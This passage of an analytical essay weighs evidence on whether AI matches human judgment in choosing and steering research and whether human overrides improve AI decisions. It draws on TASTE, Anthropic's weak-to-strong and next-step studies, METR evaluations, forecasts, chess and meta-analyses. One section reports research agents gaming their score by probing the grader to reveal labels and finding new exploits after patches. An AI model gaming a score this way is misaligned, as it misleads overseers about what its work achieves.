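Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would typically have scored about 60 percent too. The ranking therefore means little. It also depends on the wording of the task. According to the paper's charts, Opus 5 scored 51 percent when asked to predict the researcher's judgment and 62 percent when asked for its own.

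The 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions provide better evidence of skill. When Fable 5 could see those questions, it agreed with the researchers 69 percent of the time, which is hard to explain by guessing. Other researchers agreed with them 76 percent of the time on such pairs.

Fable 5's accuracy was 31 percent on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, compared with 82 percent for people. Models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but it lowered Fable 5's accuracy on the other 74 pairs to 61 percent.

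People beat Fable 5 by 17 points on the whole test, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The true margin of error is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse just 50 proposals and one researcher set 38 of the answers. On pairs from different questions, people lead by 7 points with a margin of error of about 15, so they and Fable 5 may be level. The people had also discussed the proposals, while the models worked alone. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another about as rarely as the average model agreed with them.

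Like any test scored by agreement with experts, TASTE can't show that the experts were right, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. When experts agree about a proposal they haven't discussed, that is some evidence that they saw something real in it. But all ten experts came from one fellowship program and one research center, so they may share blind spots.

The safety researchers tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less tractable. In the first NLP study, reviewers' overall scores correlated with novelty and excitement but hardly at all with feasibility. The AI ideas that had most excited those reviewers on paper later had the largest drops in score. If the safety researchers made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would lose points on TASTE.

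### The disavowed study of scientists' judgment

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* is the discredited paper that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had cited on AI and inequality. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It described about a thousand scientists at an unnamed company who began using an AI tool that proposed new materials. The paper reported large increases in discoveries, patents and prototypes, and attributed the best scientists' larger gains to their judgment. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a critique, notes that the paper also claimed to track how scientists divided their time between experimentation, judgment and having ideas, and that every measure showed a clear effect.

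The paper was a nearly perfect demonstration of the division-of-labor claim, and it spread quickly. The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service all cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Futurism reports that Nature and The Atlantic also covered it.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university and said nobody should rely on the findings. MIT did not disclose the details of its review, citing student privacy laws. The online archive that hosted the paper then removed it, according to an editor's note from The Atlantic.

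Toner-Rodgers's paper is still cited in arguments about taste. The essay *The Future of Taste* suggests that people may keep an advantage in setting direction after AI takes over the rest of intellectual work. A reader's comment below it cites the paper as evidence that AI depends on top scientists' judgment, and no correction follows.

The claim could still be true despite the disavowal, but the remaining evidence is much weaker. In the first NLP study, one of the three researchers also picked 49 ideas by hand from the AI's output. Reviewers gave his picks an overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the program's own picks. His choices seem to have helped, but the reviewers saw only proposals, and scores for proposals hardly predicted how the projects turned out.

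### Whether people judge research ideas better

Tests of the second premise, that AI is worse than skilled people at strategic judgment, gave conflicting results depending on how they were scored. A specially trained AI did at least as well as the experts when answers were scored against experimental results, but people did better than every model when the score depended on other researchers' preferences.

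The tests differ in more than scoring. Wen and colleagues trained their system on thousands of examples, while TASTE used general models. Giving those models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments raised Kimi K3 from 59 to 66 percent but lowered Opus 5 from 51 to 41. The researchers in TASTE could also talk to each other, which the NLP experts apparently could not, and discussion might have improved the experts' predictions.

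The outcome-scored result is better evidence of skill, and it casts doubt on the second premise when the task is to predict which of two methods will work better. But a method can win on every benchmark and still not be worth developing. TASTE comes closer to testing whether a project is worth doing, and for that judgment the premise may be true of researchers who have discussed the options. It is still unknown whether following their preferences leads to better research.

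The obvious way to test the proposals in TASTE would be to carry them out, but the fellowship allows two people four months for each project, so all 50 would take about 33 person-years. AI agents that run whole projects could greatly reduce the human work, but experts would still have to judge which findings mattered.

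## Choosing problems and steering research

AI companies already give agents whole research projects, though most of these have a clearer measure of success than the proposals in TASTE. The companies have also published some data, mostly from research on AI itself, on which decisions their researchers still make.

### From carrying out tasks to choosing goals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described three levels of work that its employees move through as they gain experience.

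| Level | Anthropic's example | Its models in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | Fix a broken export button | Wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted |
| Find the method for a goal | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load | Succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks |
| Choose the goal | Decide what a team should build next quarter | Still well behind people |

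At the first level, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold the following April. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. At the second level, an engineer gave Claude access to a system in which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, with little explanation. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. The 76 percent success rate, as judged by another Claude, was 50 points higher than six months earlier.

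These levels are ordered by seniority, which may not match how hard the work is for AI. Companies leave large decisions to senior people partly because mistakes in them do more damage. The levels also overlap, since choosing what to build next quarter is part of the method for reaching the company's larger goals. An agent that can work on one goal for weeks has to choose many smaller goals along the way, so some of what now counts as choosing goals will become part of finding the method.

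OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. The company says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展*, by the journalist 龙, summarizes the company's figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Only a small part of the text they produced was about deciding what to do or whether to continue. This is poor evidence of what the agents could do, because a decision to stop a project can take one sentence and researchers may not have asked agents to make such decisions.

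### The next-step study

Anthropic also tested how well its models steer an investigation. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that led the work astray before it recovered. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

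Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The improvement is probably real, though, because both models were tested on the same moments and two other models scored in between.

Winning 51 percent of the comparisons does not show that the models were as good as the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made mistakes. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80 percent of the time, independently. When the researcher chose badly, the model would still choose well 80 percent of the time, so it would win at least that often despite being no better overall. A model that wins 64 percent of such comparisons could therefore be worse than the researcher.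 It could also be as good, if researchers tend to make mistakes at moments that are hard for models too.

Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions were better about 20 percent of the time. If every moment were either a detour or a strong move, and a model won 64 percent of comparisons on detours and 20 percent on strong moves, researchers would have to take a detour 68 percent of the time for the model to win half of all comparisons. If they took one a tenth of the time, the model would win 24 percent. This estimate is rough because many moments fall in between, and a model can't win by suggesting the same strong move as the researcher.

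The second test checked whether the judge favored Claude's suggestions. It didn't favor them on both sets, so any bias can't be extreme. But the judge knew only where the researcher's choice had led, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The AI research ideas that looked best on paper lost most of their appeal once people had tried them.

Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of such decisions, which is a good reason to measure them. But the researchers had already decided what to investigate, so the study tests the ability to find a method more than the ability to choose a goal.

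### Nine agents on an open problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers want a method that makes the stronger model better than its teacher. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

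(score with the method − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 when trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 recovers half the gap.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

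The comparison was uneven because the agents had far more working hours than two people could fit into a week and could build on the researchers' four methods. They could also submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them on the test data, which let them tune their methods to that data. Even so, their best method also helped on tasks they had not used to develop it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

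People made the largest choices before the agents started. They chose the problem, partly because its single objective score made it unusually easy to automate, and they designed the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example got. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

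When Wen and colleagues gave more detailed guidance, prescribing a sequence of steps from proposing ideas to writing the code, the agents did worse than when they planned their own work. Agents that planned for themselves ran small experiments to test an idea before committing to larger ones. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers' directions therefore seem to have helped by spreading the agents across different ideas, not because the researchers knew which idea would work.

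Claude couldn't easily replace even this contribution. Wen and colleagues had it write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the ideas were heavily concentrated in a few directions. Many that sounded principled also failed in practice, as happened in the studies of AI research proposals.

People also had to keep the agents from gaming the score. Some agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

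The result also didn't clearly transfer to a full-size model. The researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap. They tested only one idea and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so other ideas might have transferred. Still, much of what people mean by research taste is knowing which results will matter outside the original experiment.

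In a later project, Anthropic used Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, including deception and flattery. The methods held up better this time, working on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those it had worked with. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

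People again chose the problems and the benchmarks, and the agents again showed little variety. Ninety-eight percent of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same published technique. In both projects, Claude was much better at improving a score than at spreading its effort across different approaches.

### Who directed the discoveries of fall 2026

In fall 2026, AI solved problems that generations of mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve. These discoveries are much more impressive than closing a gap between two small models, but people contributed more to some than to others.

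The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in November he had found with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge therefore supplied direction at the start, when there were presumably the most approaches to choose from, and Claude took over more of the work as it progressed.

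Claude had less help with 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Many results in computer science relied on the assumption that solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved this, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the faster algorithm with no human input. It was bold to look for an algorithm that so much published work assumed could not exist, and researchers guided by conventional taste might have avoided it.

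However, a famous open problem tests the ability to find a method much more than the ability to choose a problem. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, so choosing it required no taste. Anyone attempting it also knew what would count as success, and a computer could check every step of a finished proof.

Working on famous problems still involves some choice. Somebody has to decide which problem is within reach, and a long proof requires many decisions about which intermediate results to aim for. A correct proof shows that enough of these decisions were good, but a laboratory director gets no such confirmation of her five-year plan. An AI would give stronger evidence of skill at choosing problems if it raised a question itself that experts had overlooked and that later turned out to matter.

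An announcement from Anthropic in September came closer to this. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. But the dispute that followed was largely about who had directed the search. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

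Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. This is a better response to the suspicion of copying than to Mestre's point about guidance. If people told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for, the discovery is another case of AI finding a method to reach a goal that humans chose. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so it was too early to judge the discovery's importance.

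### Research tasks without an automatic score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that these horizons were doubling roughly every four months. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America.

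METR also gave models research tasks that no computer can score. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task, like TASTE, is scored by expert opinion, but that opinion is stronger evidence here because the evaluations were meant for METR to use, and its staff are in a good position to know whether it could.

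The models are also improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both this and the staff's verdict can be true only if a design can clear the bar without being useful.

People designed the evaluation in the weak-to-strong project. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in safety research, now that agents can propose and test ideas cheaply. An agent that designs a poor measure of success may spend hundreds of hours improving the wrong thing. METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in June when Claude Mythos 5, working on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

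METR has few tests of this kind. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it could compare the model's scores on 212 benchmarks with other Anthropic models' scores, but could run only a few of its own evaluations. One of those, Sunlight, has an agent conduct open-ended research and write a report. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

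So far, AI research fits the third premise, that the gap in judgment will close last. Models became very good at carrying out experiments while still poor at deciding what to measure. But that gap is narrowing. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year, and their share of wins in the next-step study rose by 13 percentage points in about five months.

It is much harder to say whether AI's judgment is catching up with its execution or falling further behind. METR measures execution in hours of human work, but its bar for evaluation design has no such units. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tests also compare judgment only with other intellectual work. Showing that judgment will be the last human advantage of any kind would require comparing it with work such as nursing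 and plumbing too.

### How much taste progress requires

*When AI builds itself* also argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if AI never learns to choose problems well. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If people spent most of their time setting directions, which is only a few percent of the work, each person could steer far more research than before.

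Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a limit on how much AI could speed up the work. If a fraction *s* of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

| Share of work spent setting directions | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times as fast | 20 times as fast |
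| 20% | 3.6 times as fast | 5 times as fast |

The share may not stay at 5 percent. When experiments are easier to run, they produce more results to interpret and more possible next steps, and somebody has to choose among them. Anthropic reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

The essay raises the objection that choosing what to work on matters most. Amdahl's law accounts for the time a decision takes, but not for its consequences. A director may choose a problem in a week and commit her laboratory to it for five years. If she chooses badly, faster experiments will only get her to a result nobody needs sooner. Anthropic replies that most progress doesn't depend on rare brilliant choices. This is persuasive for improving an existing kind of model, where researchers broadly know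 what they want, but less so for a field that is pursuing the wrong goal.

Wen and colleagues suggest instead that trying many ideas might replace taste. For example, a researcher with excellent taste whose directions succeed 30 percent of the time would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success if she could try only three. Agents whose directions succeed 10 percent of the time would have an 88 percent chance if they could try 20.

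This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, each takes few resources, and success is easy to recognize. The weak-to-strong agents' attempts took few resources, but they were independent only after people had given the agents different directions, and success was easy to recognize only because people designed a score and kept the agents from cheating on it. The biology laboratory would also fail the resource condition, since each attempt occupies two researchers for three months. Taste should therefore keep its value longest where experiments are slow or where only an expert can tell whether a result matters.

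Progress at Anthropic provides some evidence for the incremental view. METR estimates that the company's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Research can therefore speed up considerably while AI still lags at choosing goals. But Anthropic's researchers were presumably supplying plenty of taste themselves, so this doesn't show that progress would continue without any.

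The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, includes research taste in its model of AI progress as a separate skill from coding. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste lets it learn more from each experiment by choosing directions and interpreting results more skillfully. In the model, both skills improve with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for advances in algorithms.

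Each skill has its own milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also replace researchers' taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

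If AI's research taste lags, the Automated Coder can still arrive on time, but the Superhuman AI Researcher comes later. The delay depends on how much AI has already sped up research. Suppose that when coding is fully automated, AI would still need four years to match the best researchers' taste at the pace before AI sped up research. If AI has doubled that pace, it needs two years, and if AI has quadrupled it, one year. Automating execution would therefore shorten the period in which people keep an advantage in judgment.

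That reasoning assumes that taste will improve along with everything else. *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that more computing power and data can't produce a great researcher's judgment, and that doing so would take a new idea, such as a different network design. The delay would then last until somebody found that idea. Faster experiments might help, but nobody could estimate the date by extrapolating from today's progress. Anthropic considers such a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has continued to improve.

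The group recently moved its forecasts much earlier. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50 percent chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

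That estimate measures how fast models are improving, not how well they choose research problems, so someone who thinks research taste will be the bottleneck could accept it and still reject the 2027 date. To persuade that person, the forecasters would need evidence that AI is also getting better at choosing problems. METR's tests of evaluation design are closer to such evidence than its time horizons are.

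## Whether a person improves an AI's decisions

Even if AI becomes better than the best researchers at choosing problems, as those forecasters expect, a person who reviews its choices might still improve them. This possibility is part of the fifth premise, that decisions are better or safer with a person involved. Whether the person improves decisions depends on what happens when the person and the AI disagree.

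### When an override helps

An override is a person's replacement of an AI's recommendation with a different choice. If a person reviews every recommendation and either accepts or overrides it, then:

team accuracy = AI's accuracy + override rate × (person's accuracy on the overridden cases − AI's accuracy on the overridden cases)

When a person accepts an AI's decision, the team and the AI give the same answer, so only the decisions the person overrides can make the team more or less accurate than the AI alone. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 decisions and a manager overrides 15 of the 100, only those 15 can move the team's total above or below 80.

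| What happened | Overrides | Effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The manager corrected an error | 5 | +5 |
| The manager spoiled a right answer | 8 | −8 |
| Both were wrong | 2 | 0 |

On these 15 decisions the manager is right a third of the time and the AI just over half the time. The team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.15 × (5/15 − 8/15) = 0.77, so the company would have done better to follow the AI every time. The manager might not notice, since she can point to five mistakes she prevented.

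A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its decisions. Imagine a purchasing manager who would be right in only 60 of the 100 decisions if she worked alone. But she talks to suppliers every week and knows which ones are in trouble, which the AI can't tell from its data. She overrides only the 10 recommendations that rely on a troubled supplier. She is right in 7 of these, the AI in 2, and both are wrong in 1. The team is now right in 85 decisions, up from 80 for the AI alone. This gain doesn't depend on her overall accuracy. It depends on her knowing something the AI doesn't and leaving its other recommendations alone. If the company let the AI read her correspondence with suppliers, she might no longer improve its decisions.

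The more accurate an AI is, the less a person can improve its decisions. When a decision has only two options, an override is right exactly when the AI is wrong, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 such decisions, a manager who overrides 15 can correct at most 5 and must reverse at least 10 that were right, so the team gets at most 90 right. To improve the results as the AI gets better, she has to override it less often and choose her overrides more carefully.

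### Human–computer chess teams

Chess players have tested such partnerships since the late 1990s. After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he wanted to create the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each consulting a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers protected Topalov from the tactical mistakes that Kasparov usually punished.

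*The Rise and Fall*, a web history, reports that Viswanathan Anand won later events in this format from 1999 to 2001 and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002. Both men also became world champions in ordinary chess, which suggests that human skill still mattered when everyone had a computer.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament. According to Kasparov, quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), anyone could team up with other people or computers, and the prize money attracted groups of grandmasters who used several computers at once. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions, in a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process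 was superior to a strong computer alone and to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The amateurs were presumably good at noticing which positions to have their computers examine for longer, which is a different skill from finding the best move. One tournament is weak evidence for a general law about process, but people were clearly still useful. Around the same time, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, a promoter of computer-assisted chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer.

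No single match marks when people stopped improving a chess program's play. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* recounts that Kasparov came to think the competition between people and machines was over for good. In correspondence chess, where players can use computers and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so better human judgment rarely wins a game. The best programs make few errors, and a person who can't see as far ahead can seldom identify them.

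People therefore remained useful for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion. AI could likewise surpass executives at strategy, and their help could still improve its decisions until its remaining errors became too rare or too subtle for people to find.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

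| Performance of human–AI teams | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating something, such as text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
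| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The comparison with people alone matters when a law requires a person to decide, but a company free to choose should care more about the comparison with the better of the two.

One of the pooled experiments kept the AI's accuracy and the kind of participant the same across several tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, overriding it lost the team four right answers per hundred reviews and gained it 17 per hundred bird pictures.

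Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. If so, the fifth premise mostly depends on the second, that AI is worse than skilled people. Where AI already outperforms people, as on the Kickstarter projects, giving a person the final say is likely to lower accuracy. Csaszar and colleagues found that human–AI hybrids did not beat the best model on those projects.

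Two common remedies, having the AI explain its recommendation and having it state how confident it was, did not improve teams' results on average. Dividing a task in advance, so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at, is more promising. But only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance determines which scores higher in an experiment, and the team is then compared with that inflated score. This bias can't explain why teams gained so much when people were stronger and lost so much when the AI was. A more serious limitation is that results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain why. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models, and tasks like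 sorting reviews or pictures are very different from choosing which market to enter.

### Combining answers without an override

A person can contribute without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people's diagnoses with AI's were significantly more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors. A rule combines the separate answers, so nobody in the group has to know when the AI is wrong.

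People can improve an AI's decisions by voting with it if they are accurate enough. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no decisions, two people are each right 70 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The majority is then right 83 percent of the time, more than the AI alone. If the people are each right only 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 74 percent of the time, and the AI should decide by itself or have more votes.

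Executives who attend the same meetings and read the same reports are unlikely to make independent errors, so a vote among them would improve accuracy less than if their errors were independent. The improvement would be even smaller if they had all consulted the same AI first.

### Managers with an AI adviser

Two recent trials gave AI to people with business experience. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports a trial in which 348 participants watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter products, a water-filter bottle and a charging device, and predicted which would be more successful. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each product. The bottle was more successful. With AI's help, the managers considered more factors but predicted no better.

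| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

Without a time limit, AI users' lists of pros and cons covered 9.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for people working alone. Kanis and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy, but the trial could easily have missed one. Across both time conditions, AI users did about 8 percentage points better, with a margin of error of about 10. The trial also used only one pair of products, so it can't show how the advice would work on others. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to supply pros and cons from the videos, so the trial tested AI as a source of arguments, not whether people would improve on its prediction.

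Camuffo and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In December 2024, 976 managers each wrote a plan for a profitable startup that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years, then revised it. Some revised alone, some with GPT-4o, and some with a system of three specialized GPT-4o assistants that guided them in setting out the reasoning behind their plan. Two experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

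Plans revised with GPT-4o improved by about a quarter of a point more, on a five-point scale, than plans revised without AI. This fits the meta-analysis, in which AI helped more with creative tasks. The three-assistant system made managers more optimistic about their plans but did not improve the plans on average.

The effect of the three-assistant system also depended on who used it. It raised the quality of plans by 0.42 points among the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience. Among the 113 participants with doctorates, it raised their own estimate of the plan's chance of success by 8 percentage points but did not significantly improve quality. Experience may help people recognize good suggestions, as it may have helped the successful business owners in Kenya. But the gain for experienced managers was barely significant, and Camuffo and colleagues tested several outcomes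 in several groups, so the finding needs to be replicated. They describe the gain as coming without inflated confidence, although these managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that rise may have been justified, since their plans had improved.

The two trials can show whether AI improves a manager's work. Neither measured what the AI could do alone, so they can't show whether the manager improves the AI's work.

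People can also help before the AI decides, by telling it what it needs to know. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business decisions that each contained three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Gemini 2.5 Pro asked clarifying questions, and three management experts answered them. With the answers, the model's decisions followed the stated constraints better, scoring 4.5 out of 5 instead of 3.2. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because a model can hardly follow a constraint that nobody has made clear. Still, a manager can help by settling what the company wants, even if the AI is better at working out how to achieve it.

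### Forecasters with AI

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from combining superforecasters with AI. It reasons that AI does well on subjects with plenty of data, such as weather, sports and finance, while people do better when data are sparse and conditions are changing. It adds that people also formulate the right questions beforehand.

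Such a combination could beat both partners. Suppose two events both happen. An AI had given the first a 90 percent chance and the second 50 percent, while a superforecaster had given them 50 and 90 percent. Each forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts would give both events a 70 percent chance and lower the score to 0.09. The average scores better because the two made different errors, and it would have changed nothing if their forecasts had been the same.

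Because the best people and the best bots were nearly tied in 2026, combining them is more attractive, provided they make different mistakes. The post argues for the combination without testing it, though, and some of its evidence is out of date. It says superforecasters were almost 50 percent more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions, but Cassi's system has since passed them, in July.

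Metaculus's tournaments offer an indirect test, because its professionals use language models in their work. In 2026 the professionals as a team finished about level with the bots, so adding professional judgment to a language model did not produce a large lead over the best bots. But the professionals may have used AI only lightly, and nobody measured how they would have done without it. A direct test would give the same questions to forecasters alone, AI alone, and forecasters with AI. Metaculus could run an easier test on its existing data by averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts.

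### Deference to the machine

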